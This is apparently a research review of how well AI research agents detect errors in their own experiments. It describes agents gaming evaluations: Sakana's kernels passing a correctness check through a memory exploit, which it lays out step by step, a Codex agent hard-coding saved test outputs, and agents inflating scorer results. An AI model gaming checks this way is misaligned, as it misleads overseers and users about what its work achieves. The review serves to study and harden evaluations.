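If an agent rechecks only its disappointing runs, the bugs it misses will tend to make its ideas look better than they are. Suppose twenty runs each contain a bug, which raises the score in ten of them and lowers it in the other ten, and the agent fixes all ten that lower it. It has removed half of its bugs and can honestly say that it debugs carefully. But if it writes a paper about each apparent gain, it will write ten false papers, as many as if it had checked nothing. It has also removed the ten inexplicably bad scores that might have warned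 a reader that the code was unreliable. If it had instead checked every run and caught half of each kind of bug, it would have removed the same number of bugs and written only five false papers.

Researchers have good reason to check disappointing runs, because a bug may be hiding an idea that works. The harm comes from not checking the promising runs too. In this example, checking them would add little work, since only ten of the 100 runs show a gain.

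Random variation makes the problem worse. If an idea with no effect has a 5 percent chance of looking significant in any one run, and the agent keeps rerunning it until it does, the chance of a false success within ten runs is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

In the InnovationEval study, agents trained many near-identical models and submitted the best result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that little of the claimed improvement remained once the selection that went beyond the rules was removed.

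A harness can be designed in a way that gives bad results more scrutiny than good ones. In the Lossfunk system, an agent evaluated the output of each experiment, and a separate revision agent stepped in only if the first agent judged the experiment a failure. An apparent success caused by a bug would have moved on towards the paper unless the first evaluation caught it. The crash-and-retry loop has a similar effect because it repairs only programs that crash, not those that finish with results that look too good.

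It is uncertain whether agents are more likely to investigate bad results than good ones. The broken baseline in the heating study and the premature claims of success at Lossfunk suggest that they are, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* the agents withdrew attractive claims of their own in favour of negative results. Settling the question would require counting how often agents investigate good and bad surprises of the same size.

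### Planting a wrong result

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. It turns 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises in which an agent picks a subtopic, proposes a study and receives a result in words. The agent can then repeat the study, move on or draw a conclusion. With a set probability, the environment replaces the real finding with a plausible one that contradicts the paper. Cui counts the false result as spotted if the agent's next step is to repeat the study.

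The agents generally asked for more repeats as false results became more common, but they weren't necessarily repeating the right studies. Cui also showed models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid. The models tested included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and many were right only about half the time, close to guessing. In the longer exercise, the share of false results that agents asked to repeat could be even lower. Cui attributes this to "cognitive tunneling", in which the agent concentrates on making progress and keeping a coherent story.

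The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Someone who guesses between "valid" and "invalid" will be right half the time, but an agent that picks its next step at random won't repeat half of its studies. An agent might also doubt a result and look for confirmation in a related study, which would count as a miss. A full comparison would also need the false alarm rate, which is how often each agent repeated a study whose result was genuine. The false results were designed to be plausible, and an agent without access to the underlying data had little to judge them by.

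No published study appears to have planted an implausibly good result in an agent's own experiment. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) comes close by inflating 25 of 50 research claims, but separate auditing agents had to find the inflated ones after the research was over. Kraishan planted wrong values while an agent was working, but in tasks such as booking travel, where a higher number doesn't mean the agent did better.

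Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by having an agent repeat the mirroring study many times and secretly altering the program in two thirds of the runs. In one third, a leak of test pictures would lower the error rate by 7 points, to about 1 percent. In another third, a fault would raise it by 7 points, to about 15 percent. The share of unaltered runs that the agent investigates would give the false alarm rate. The difference between the shares it investigates in the two altered groups would measure how much more readily it questions bad results than good ones.

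## How have false breakthroughs passed a system's own checks?

Agents have produced implausibly good results without anyone planting them. In the best-known case, the developers believed them and published them.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels for Nvidia's CUDA platform. Kernels are small programs that each carry out one calculation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. The company said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

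The technical paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported more modest results. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 PyTorch calculations in the KernelBench test set, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. Speedups of 50 times or more came from a handful of tasks.

For each task, language models first translated the PyTorch code into a kernel, then searched for faster versions. During the search, the models were given up to five earlier kernels that had passed a correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asked to write new ones. A kernel passed if its output matched PyTorch's within a small tolerance.

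Sakana later admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid this check. Other researchers have described how such an exploit works. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that KernelBench ran the PyTorch version first and the new kernel second, so the kernel could pick up PyTorch's result. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lists a variant that it links to a Sakana kernel for triangular matrices:

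1. The harness runs the PyTorch version, which leaves a copy of the right answer in a block of memory.
2. The software frees that block for reuse without erasing it.
3. The new kernel requests a block for its own output and may get the same one.
4. The kernel does nothing.
5. The harness compares the block with the right answer, and they match.

The check confirmed that the output block held the right numbers, but not that the kernel had calculated them. Because a kernel that does nothing is very fast, the search would rank it first and show it to the models as the best example so far.

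Halfacree reports that Sakana threw out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The developers therefore knew about this kind of cheating before the announcement, but their check still missed other cases.

People outside the company found the problem within days. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user on X measured a threefold slowdown instead of the speedup Sakana had claimed. OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer traced the fault to a subtle error in the code. By 24 February Sakana had apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised to revise the paper.

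### Tasks with the same answer every time

The memory exploit was only part of the problem. In a September 2025 follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana examined 200 of the KernelBench tasks and judged roughly 90 of them compromised. A newer version of the system averaged a speedup of 3.13 on all 200 tasks, but only 1.49 without the compromised ones. These are averages from a new set of runs, so they don't show how much of the median speedup reported in February was false.

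Two of the kernels highlighted in February, each with a reported speedup of about 84 times, were for tasks on this list. One of these tasks applies a function called softmax to a single number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so a single number always becomes 1. In the follow-up, a kernel for this task returned 1 without doing the calculation and appeared to be 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its code includes a comment that the value is "always 1.0".

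The other task adjusts a set of numbers to a fixed average and then takes their average, so the answer barely depends on the input. Comparing outputs can't reveal that a kernel has skipped the calculation if the answer is always the same. February's results for this task contained a warning sign, because the first translation was already 112 times as fast as PyTorch before any search for speed, and the search then lowered this to 85 times.

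In another example from the follow-up, the kernel did the full computation, but the comparison was unfair. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only requires multiplying each row of the other matrix by one number. The PyTorch version did not use this shortcut, so a kernel that did was 51 times as fast. The speedup was real, but it reflected a weak baseline more than a good kernel, as with the broken neural network in the heating study.

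Sakana had also released more than 17,000 kernels as "verified". *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) later reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct for each of 59 problems. If that kernel gamed the task or merely called PyTorch, the study moved on to the next-fastest.

### Is the speedup physically possible?

The Stanford team behind KernelBench recommends comparing a kernel's run time with the limits of the hardware. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing among the common exploits and warns that new ones keep appearing after the team closes the old ones. But no exploit can make a chip move data faster than its memory allows. A kernel has to read its input and write its output, so

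minimum time = bytes that must be moved / memory bandwidth

Take the team's example of multiplying two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, on an Nvidia H100 chip. The kernel must read two matrices and write one:

3 × 4,096² × 2 ≈ 101 million bytes

The chip's memory can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. The multiplication needs 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least about 0.14 milliseconds. The kernel can't finish in less than the larger of these two times.

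Suppose PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds. The largest possible speedup is then

0.2 / 0.14 ≈ 1.4

and a reported speedup of 50 would mean a run time of 0.004 milliseconds. Nobody needs to find the exploit to know that the result is wrong. The Stanford team adds that even a time close to the limit deserves a closer look, because most well-written kernels are slower.

For simpler operations, memory bandwidth usually limits speed. Multiplying each row of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by one number, at four bytes per number, requires reading 67 million bytes and writing 67 million, which takes at least 0.04 milliseconds. If a wasteful PyTorch version takes 2 milliseconds, a 50-fold speedup is physically possible. Comparing a kernel's time with this limit can therefore reveal that it skipped work, but not that the baseline was unfair, as it was for diagonal matrices.

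The calculation also assumes that the data start in the chip's main memory. Small arrays may still be in its faster cache from an earlier run, and a kernel that does all the work can then beat the limit. Very small tasks are also a problem because starting the kernel takes longer than the computation itself. Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks finished within microseconds, so the team made them larger. One task's running time rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

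All of this takes a few lines of arithmetic and the chip's data sheet. An agent could do it before reporting a result, and would then have an expected range to compare its numbers against, which agents often lack.

### Visible and held-out scores

Most research claims have no such physical limit, so another option is to keep part of the evaluation secret from the agent. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), from the company Weco AI, used this method to measure how often apparent improvements were real. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) include the full study in *SpecBench*, their later work on larger programs.

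Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 had 100 steps to improve a piece of code. At each step they edited the code, ran the visible evaluation and selected candidates to develop further. On 43 kernel tasks, the visible score measured the speed of the kernel by itself, and the held-out score measured how fast a whole neural network trained when it used the kernel. On 10 problems such as scheduling and packing, the agents saw a few test cases and the held-out score covered the full set.

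The study counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the held-out score did not. This happened in 73.8 percent of the kernel results and 46.8 percent of the other results. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the share of visible successes and the share of held-out successes grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 points after 100.

The label is broader than the usual meaning of reward hacking. Suppose an operation takes up 1 percent of a network's training time. A kernel that legitimately doubles the operation's speed saves only 0.5 percent of training time. Normal variation in timing can hide a gain that small, so the study may count the kernel as a hack. Other kernels were useless for training because they switched off the gradients it needs. The 73.8 percent figure measures how often visible gains failed to carry over, and an unknown part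 of it is cheating.

The researchers also tried self-review. They showed the model the history of its search, asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark, and added any warning to later prompts. The table gives the percentage of results counted as hacking.

| When the model reviewed its search | Kernel tasks | Scheduling, packing and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| At random, after 10% of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
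| At random, after 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| At random, after 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Part of the pattern is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing after 15 percent of steps should help when 10 and 20 percent don't. The last row is more interesting because it tests scrutiny of promising results. This helped on kernels, but hacking rose by about 20 points on the other problems, though the increase is uncertain because there were only ten of them. The review added no new tests, and the model could rely only on its own judgement and the same visible scores.

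*SpecBench* reports a more flagrant case. An agent using OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Its final version passed 97 percent of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved their outputs, and written 2,900 lines of code that looked up the saved output for each program. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search discarded the real compiler because its visible score was lower.

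Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked alone but failed when combined. An agent's database program passed all the visible tests, which covered one kind of query at a time, but only 35 percent of the held-out tests, which mixed several kinds.

Reward hacking can decrease even when a system is selected for its score. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote its own harness and kept the versions with better grades. Later versions hacked less often than earlier ones on 38 combinations of kernel and training setup that were not used in the selection. The study could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

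### Loopholes that agents wrote down

In Ganesan's Infinity Machine, agents gamed a scoring program in four incidents, usually within one round of the search. One was the neural network that appeared to have a single parameter. Another involved a quantum code, which stores information in seven quantum bits so that errors can be detected. The largest known code of this kind holds 24 states, and nobody knows whether one with 25 exists. The other two came from a search for planets in data from the TESS space telescope, which records the dip in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it.

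| Claim | What the scorer tested | How the false result passed | Who noticed first | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adder with one parameter | Number of declared parameters and correct sums | Four weights became constants in the code | The agents, when asked about review risks | Count such constants, giving five |
| A quantum code with 25 states | Size, with credit for coming close | A near miss outscored the confirmed code with 24 | The operator | Give credit only for much smaller errors |
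| Planets that crossed their star once | Dips in the star's light | Glitches counted as dips of 500 to 1,200 percent | The operator | Add physical limits and tests for glitches |
| Planets seen once or twice | Dips, with no limit on the number of such claims | One agent submitted 279 of them | The agent, in its notebook | Require three dips and cap the rest |

A physical limit would also have ruled out the dips of 500 to 1,200 percent, since a star can't lose more than 100 percent of its light.

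In two of the four incidents, the agents had described the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. He concludes that reading agents' notebooks is a way to detect gaming that takes little effort, but it would have missed the other two incidents, and one of the disclosures came only because someone had asked about risks. Disclosing the loophole also had no effect on the score. The agent that planned to submit many single dips explained in its notebook where the extra credit would come from, and still received it.

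The system avoided one false discovery by checking the record online. In the first run without human help, an agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes and gave the record as 215 codewords. Its scoring program was correct and passed the automatic tests on known cases. A second agent with internet access then found that a public leaderboard already listed a code with 223. Without that search, the system could have rediscovered a public result and announced it as new.

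### A rare flaw and a long search

In these cases the check measured something that is usually present when the claim is true, such as a matching output or a passed test. The search tried many candidates and kept the one with the best score, so even a check that is almost always right could pass a false result.

Sakana's archive contains 30,615 kernels for 250 tasks, or about 122 per task. Suppose one kernel in a thousand exploits a loophole, independently of the others. The chance that a task has at least one such kernel is

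1 − 0.999¹²² ≈ 0.11

About 11 percent of the tasks would end with a false winner even though the check judged 99.9 percent of the kernels correctly, because a kernel that skips its work will usually be the fastest. The real figure could be higher because the search shows successful kernels to the models, which can copy the exploit. A developer who tests the check on a few typical kernels would probably never see it fail.

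People discovered the false results by using information that had played no part in the selection. Users timed the kernels on their own machines, the Weco researchers ran held-out tests, and Ganesan looked at what the agents had submitted.

These cases can't show how often a system's checks fail. The AI CUDA Engineer became famous because its claim was spectacular and Sakana published the kernels for anyone to test. If a company had announced a false speedup of 1.3, or used one internally, the error might never have come out. Nobody has counted the correct results that passed similar checks, either. Ganesan gives a count for one project. An agent beat its starting solution's score in 39 of 104 runs, and in 8 of those 39, the gain came at least partly from a flaw in a scoring program that he later had to fix. But he wrote most of those programs himself and ran the system for only a few days,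 so the share may differ in other projects.

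## Does the checking that reasoning models learn carry over to experiments?

Many research agents run on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. These models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" and then recheck an earlier step. If this habit carried over from mathematics to experiments, better training alone would help agents catch more of their mistakes.

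### Where the rechecking comes from

Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earned a reward. When a problem has a known answer, a program can give the reward:

1. The model writes several solutions to the problem.
2. The program compares each final answer with the answer key.
3. Training makes the solutions with the right answer more likely and the others less likely.

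Reinforcement learning can teach a model to recheck its work without being asked. If redoing a sum sometimes catches a mistake, solutions that include this step will be right more often, and the model will learn to write more of them. But the reward goes to the whole solution, so training also reinforces a "let me check" that checked nothing if the answer happens to be right.

With this kind of reward, a capable model also gains more from improving its first answers than from improving its corrections. Suppose 80 percent of first answers are right, and rechecking fixes 5 percent of the wrong ones and breaks 1 percent of the right ones. By the earlier formula for revision, the final accuracy is 80.2 percent. Raising the accuracy of first answers by one percentage point raises the final accuracy by 0.94 points, while raising the share of errors fixed by one point raises it by only 0.2. As first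 answers improve, there is less reward to gain from checking them.

Experiments usually have no answer key. The training reward may also teach a model not to express doubt. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 if the model fails to put a final answer in the required box, so a model that withholds its answer scores worse than one that guesses wrong. That makes sense for a maths exercise, but a researcher sometimes has to say that a result can't be trusted and that the cause is still unknown.

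### Rewarding the check itself

Developers can also reward correction directly. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) did this with a method called SCoRe, which trains a model on its own first and second attempts. After training, the model's second answers on competition mathematics were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. It mainly learned to leave right answers alone. Its losses of right answers fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 9.5 to 14.5 percent.

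The self-correction that SCoRe taught also carried over from one set of short programming problems to another, where a second attempt raised the score by 12.2 points. A simpler method, which trained on ready-made pairs of wrong and right answers, was nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs from a fixed collection, but it made the model worse at correcting its own programs. Tests on fixed examples had also overstated how well models rated their own patches.

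Liu and colleagues train a model to judge its own work. After solving a problem, the model sees its solution again and earns a reward if it predicts exactly the score that the program gave it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted 74.5 percent of its scores correctly after this training. It predicted 26.8 percent correctly after reinforcement learning on answers alone, so learning to solve problems had not made it a good judge of its solutions.

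The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that is often wrong can score well by judging most of its answers wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 42.9 percent of its test problems, so it could have been right about 57 percent of the time by calling every answer wrong, assuming all the answers were in the required form. All three trained sizes scored above 69 percent. With four answers per problem, the two larger models beat a plain majority vote by 0.2 and 1.9 points.

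### Evidence that checking carries over

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for transfer in *S2R*. Their training examples contained a model's own wrong attempts, each followed by a check that found the mistake, and ended with a correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on 3,111 of these examples and then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems. Its score on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose from 51.0 to 81.6 percent after training on the examples, and to 84.4 percent after reinforcement learning.

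Models asked to verify an answer tended to solve the problem again and compare the results. Ma and colleagues instead asked for checks that did not re-solve the problem. With these checks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B flagged 68 percent of its wrong first answers and 17 percent of its right ones, for a J of 0.51. Re-solving flagged 57 percent of the wrong answers and 9 percent of the right ones, for a J of 0.48. An agent can't re-solve an experiment on paper, so it is encouraging that checking without re-solving worked about as well.

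The trained model also improved on tests outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows scores for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model, which did not receive this training.

| Test | Before training | After the examples | After reinforcement learning too | Standard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (FOLIO) | 37.9 | 58.1 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
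| Reasoning about code (CRUXEval) | 40.8 | 48.0 | 50.9 | 28.0 |
| Questions needing several facts (StrategyQA) | 61.1 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 81.2 |
| Science and engineering (MMLU-Pro) | 46.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 44.7 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that self-verification and self-correction are general thinking skills. The table can't establish that, because it counts correct answers rather than detected errors. They measured error detection only in mathematics. Between 71 and 95 percent of each gain was present before reinforcement learning. Some of the gains may come simply from learning to answer questions properly, since the standard version did equally well on logic.

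Accuracy can also rise on new tasks without any training on an answer key. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on maths answers, which raised its score on a set of programming problems from 58.5 to 82.9 percent. They trained another copy only on chat requests, with rewards from a model that predicts which replies people prefer. That copy scored 82.3 percent on the programming problems and 79.2 percent on a set of 500 maths problems, where the first copy scored 79.8 percent. A gain in accuracy on a new task is therefore weak evidence that a habit of checking has carried over.

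Better evidence comes from systems trained to find faults in work that has no final number to check against an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and verifies mathematical proofs. Its developers trained a verifier to identify problems in a proof, and added a second check, called meta-verification, to reduce the number of problems the verifier made up. They then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. This is closer to research than matching an answer key, but it differs from checking an experiment because everything needed to judge a proof is on the page.

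*VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to decide whether an agent that operates a computer through its screen has completed a task. The judge can send a helper to inspect the computer before giving its verdict. Its verdicts were right 74 percent of the time without inspections and 82 percent of the time with up to two rounds of them. In two environments that it had not seen in training, it beat every untrained judge, including GPT-5.4. So learned evidence-gathering can carry over to unfamiliar software, at least when the judge is reviewing another agent's work.

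### What happens after the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what reasoning models do once they have an answer. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and people who checked a sample of the marks accepted 94 percent of them. The researchers counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

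More than 90 percent of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 percent of a model's output and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2 percent is a share of all reflections, including those that began with a right answer and had nothing to correct. For example, if 80 of 100 reflections start from a right answer and the model corrects two of the other 20, the measure is 2 percent, but the model fixed 10 percent of the wrong answers. The measure also leaves out any error that a model fixes before it first states an answer.

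Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of two models' first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 percentage points, but increased the accuracy they gained by reflecting on those answers by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. They also trained two small models on example solutions, varying how many contained a successful correction. After a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B's next answer was right 5.3 percent of the time if all the examples contained a correction, and 5.0 percent if none did.

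Reflection was still worth something. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent.

### Repairing a trick question

Unlike a maths problem, which has one right answer, an experiment can go in many directions. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a task with many acceptable answers and strict rules. The models had to supply trick questions for a psychology test, each with an obvious wrong answer and a single right one, without copying from existing versions of the test. Three other language model instances judged the questions, and one objection was enough to reject a question. The models then explained what was wrong with their rejected questions and tried again.

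The share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 percent. When a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first in 85 percent of cases. Chance alone would have produced about 75 percent, because a few kinds of failure were so common.

The study told the models which questions the judges had rejected, so it tested whether they could repair an error, not whether they would notice one. The 85 percent figure also excludes every successful repair. Much of the improvement may have come from having another try, since a plain request to replace the rejected questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice the models wrote for themselves.

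The five reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the other three. Both groups gained about 22 points on average in the paper's list of scores, although the paper reports that the reasoning models gained less.

### Better solvers, worse judges of reasoning

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tests judgement separately from repair. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of it in mathematics, coding, science, following instructions or using tools, and also produced models that combined all five. Each model judged its own solutions from the final answer alone and, separately, from the reasoning alone.

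| Reinforcement learning | Score for judging final answers | Score for judging reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Following instructions | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Using tools | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five at once | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Models that solved more problems were better at judging final answers (correlation 0.63) but worse at judging reasoning (correlation −0.53). The second correlation is fragile, since it covers only nine models and the published scores give about −0.35 without the model trained on all five areas at once. Still, none of the copies trained on mathematics, coding or science became better at judging reasoning than the model they started from.

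The most hopeful result for research agents comes from the copy trained on tool use. Its reward depended on the state of a simulated workplace at the end of a task, so it had to deal with what its tools returned along the way. The researchers think this taught it to monitor its own steps. Its advantage extended to mathematics and science questions, where it had no tools.

The scores measure error-finding less directly than they seem to, because a model gave one verdict on the whole reasoning and did not have to identify the wrong step. Verdicts were graded by whether the final answer matched the answer key, so a model could lose marks for rejecting bad reasoning that had reached the right answer by luck. Some agents in the ice-detector study got right answers this way.

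Reading the reasoning could also mislead the judge. In the instruction-following test, the reasoning might include a plan to write exactly three bullet points, and the judge would approve the plan even though the output did not follow it. Experiments have the same gap between plan and execution, as in the AI Scientist's cross-validation study.

### How an experiment differs from a maths problem

An experiment has an answer key only if someone has already done the work. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) created many such keys by running existing scientific software and using its output as the target. Qwen3.8-Max solved 838 of the resulting tasks, producing 1,422 verified solutions for training. Such training can teach a model to use scientific software, but not what to do when no reference output exists.

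Measurements are also noisy. If a model works out a sum twice and gets 7.6 and 7.9, it has made a mistake, but if two runs with different seeds give error rates of 7.6% and 7.9%, both are probably fine. A habit of comparing two answers is therefore little use in an experiment unless the model also knows how much results normally vary between runs.

A model can check a calculation by redoing it in a few lines, but checking an experiment may mean rerunning it for hours. The time experiments take also limits training. The mathematics copy in *To Mix or To Merge* trained for 400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 128 problems, or 819,200 attempts in all. If every attempt were a one-hour experiment, this would take about 94 years of machine time.

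*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) addresses this bottleneck, which arises because the reward normally comes from running the agent's solution. A learned model could estimate the reward using fewer resources, but according to the paper, training against an imperfect estimate eventually makes real performance worse. If the estimate tends to err in one direction, more training can't remove the effect. An estimate that overrated good-looking results would teach an agent to trust them.

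Finally, the error may lie outside the text. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that started a training job and watched its log file. When the file stopped growing, the agent decided that the output was waiting in a buffer and kept waiting, but the job had crashed. In another run, an agent sent more than 55 messages over ten minutes to monitor a job that had stalled. Agents checked that the process existed and the GPU was busy, but not that the work was advancing. Simple changes to the prompt didn't help, and the researchers recommend training agents to monitor jobs.

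Such training needs a reward that reflects what happened outside the text. Ding and colleagues point out that this takes two separate checks, one against an accurate record of the run and one against live data. Checking only the record can reward an agent for confidently repeating an outdated fact, while checking only live data can reward it for a step that never ran.

### Testing the same model before and after

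Researchers could test whether learned checking carries over to experiments by comparing copies of one model from different stages of training. One copy would have no reinforcement learning, one would have it on maths answers, one would also have been rewarded for correctly judging its own work, and one would have practised with tools. Each copy would run the same small experiments in the same harness, without an answer key. The researchers would then use hidden, correct versions of the programs to find the silent errors in each run. They could count how often each copy questioned a wrong result before reporting it, and how often it questioned a right one.

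Training also changes which errors a model makes. A model that programs better makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so it could catch a smaller share of them even if its checking had improved. The first test would show how well each copy checks its own work. To compare the copies' checking on equal terms, the researchers would also need a second test, in which every copy continues from the same unfinished runs with the same planted errors.

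The experiment would have to be fairly large. To tell a detection rate of 20 percent from one of 30 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of finding the difference, each copy would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

runs that contain a silent error. If one run in four contains one, that makes about 1,160 runs per copy, which is feasible for experiments that take a few minutes.

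Nobody seems to have published a comparison, by October 2026, of how well a model catches errors in its own experiments before and after reasoning training. *To Mix or To Merge* comes closest. It tests how well one model checks its own work before and after several kinds of training, but that work consists of written solutions to problems with known answers. *FEATUREARC* counted how often agents overlooked failures in their own code, but did not compare stages of training. Other studies switched extended reasoning on and off. They found that longer reasoning did not help agents notice wrong values from their tools and did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias. This evidence is even less direct, because a model with its reasoning switched off has still had its training, so the results can't show what the training taught it.

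## How well do the newest systems check themselves in real research?

Without such a before-and-after comparison, the best evidence on current agents comes from people who gave them real research to do and then examined the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two such trials. A Princeton-led group gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded their work as if reviewing for the conference. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

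They had doubts about the usual alternative, sending AI-written papers to blind peer review. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers produced at little cost and mention only the ones that are accepted.

### Six days and $3,000

One question was about personas, the characters a language model can take on, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular foundation model, which makes predictions from tables, is working on data unlike the data it relies on.

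Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 for calls to the model, credits for graphics processors, web access and an initial deadline of five days. It could hand tasks to subagents, which are other instances of the model. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. People fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no advice on either question.

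Both papers failed clearly.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the tabular project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

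The researchers traced the failures to five weaknesses. The agents had poor judgment of what a publishable result requires and settled questions with small, synthetic or hand-picked data. They also responded to criticism without imagination, didn't backtrack from dead ends, managed their time and money badly, and drifted from their instructions.

The agents' first ideas were good, and both graders said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the personas agent committed to a method after five hours of exploration instead of the 42 it had planned. The tabular agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and never changed direction again, though it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both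 papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review.

The agents never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of self-review, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. For example, Africa complained that the personality traits in the study looked hand-picked, and the agent had already called them "the friendliest possible case" in its final review. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they kept the weak experiments. That is a little better than in AutoResearchEval, where agents wrote down critical flaws and then reported their conclusions unchanged.

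It isn't clear how good the self-review was, though. Both papers deserved rejection, so we don't know how often it would reject a good one. It was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human graders rejected outright.

To test whether the harness had caused the problems, the researchers repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours remaining. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one at scale. Again, its experiments were too small and its paper added nothing new.

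Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own approaches and may have preferred them. Some of the lead researchers are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they warn that their scepticism could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs.

### Claims that the agents gave up

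The same runs contain strong evidence of honest reporting. The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no case where an agent hid or misrepresented results to make its conclusion more attractive. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agent would p-hack or cherry-pick its results, and 4 of 11 had expected it to misreport whether an experiment had succeeded.

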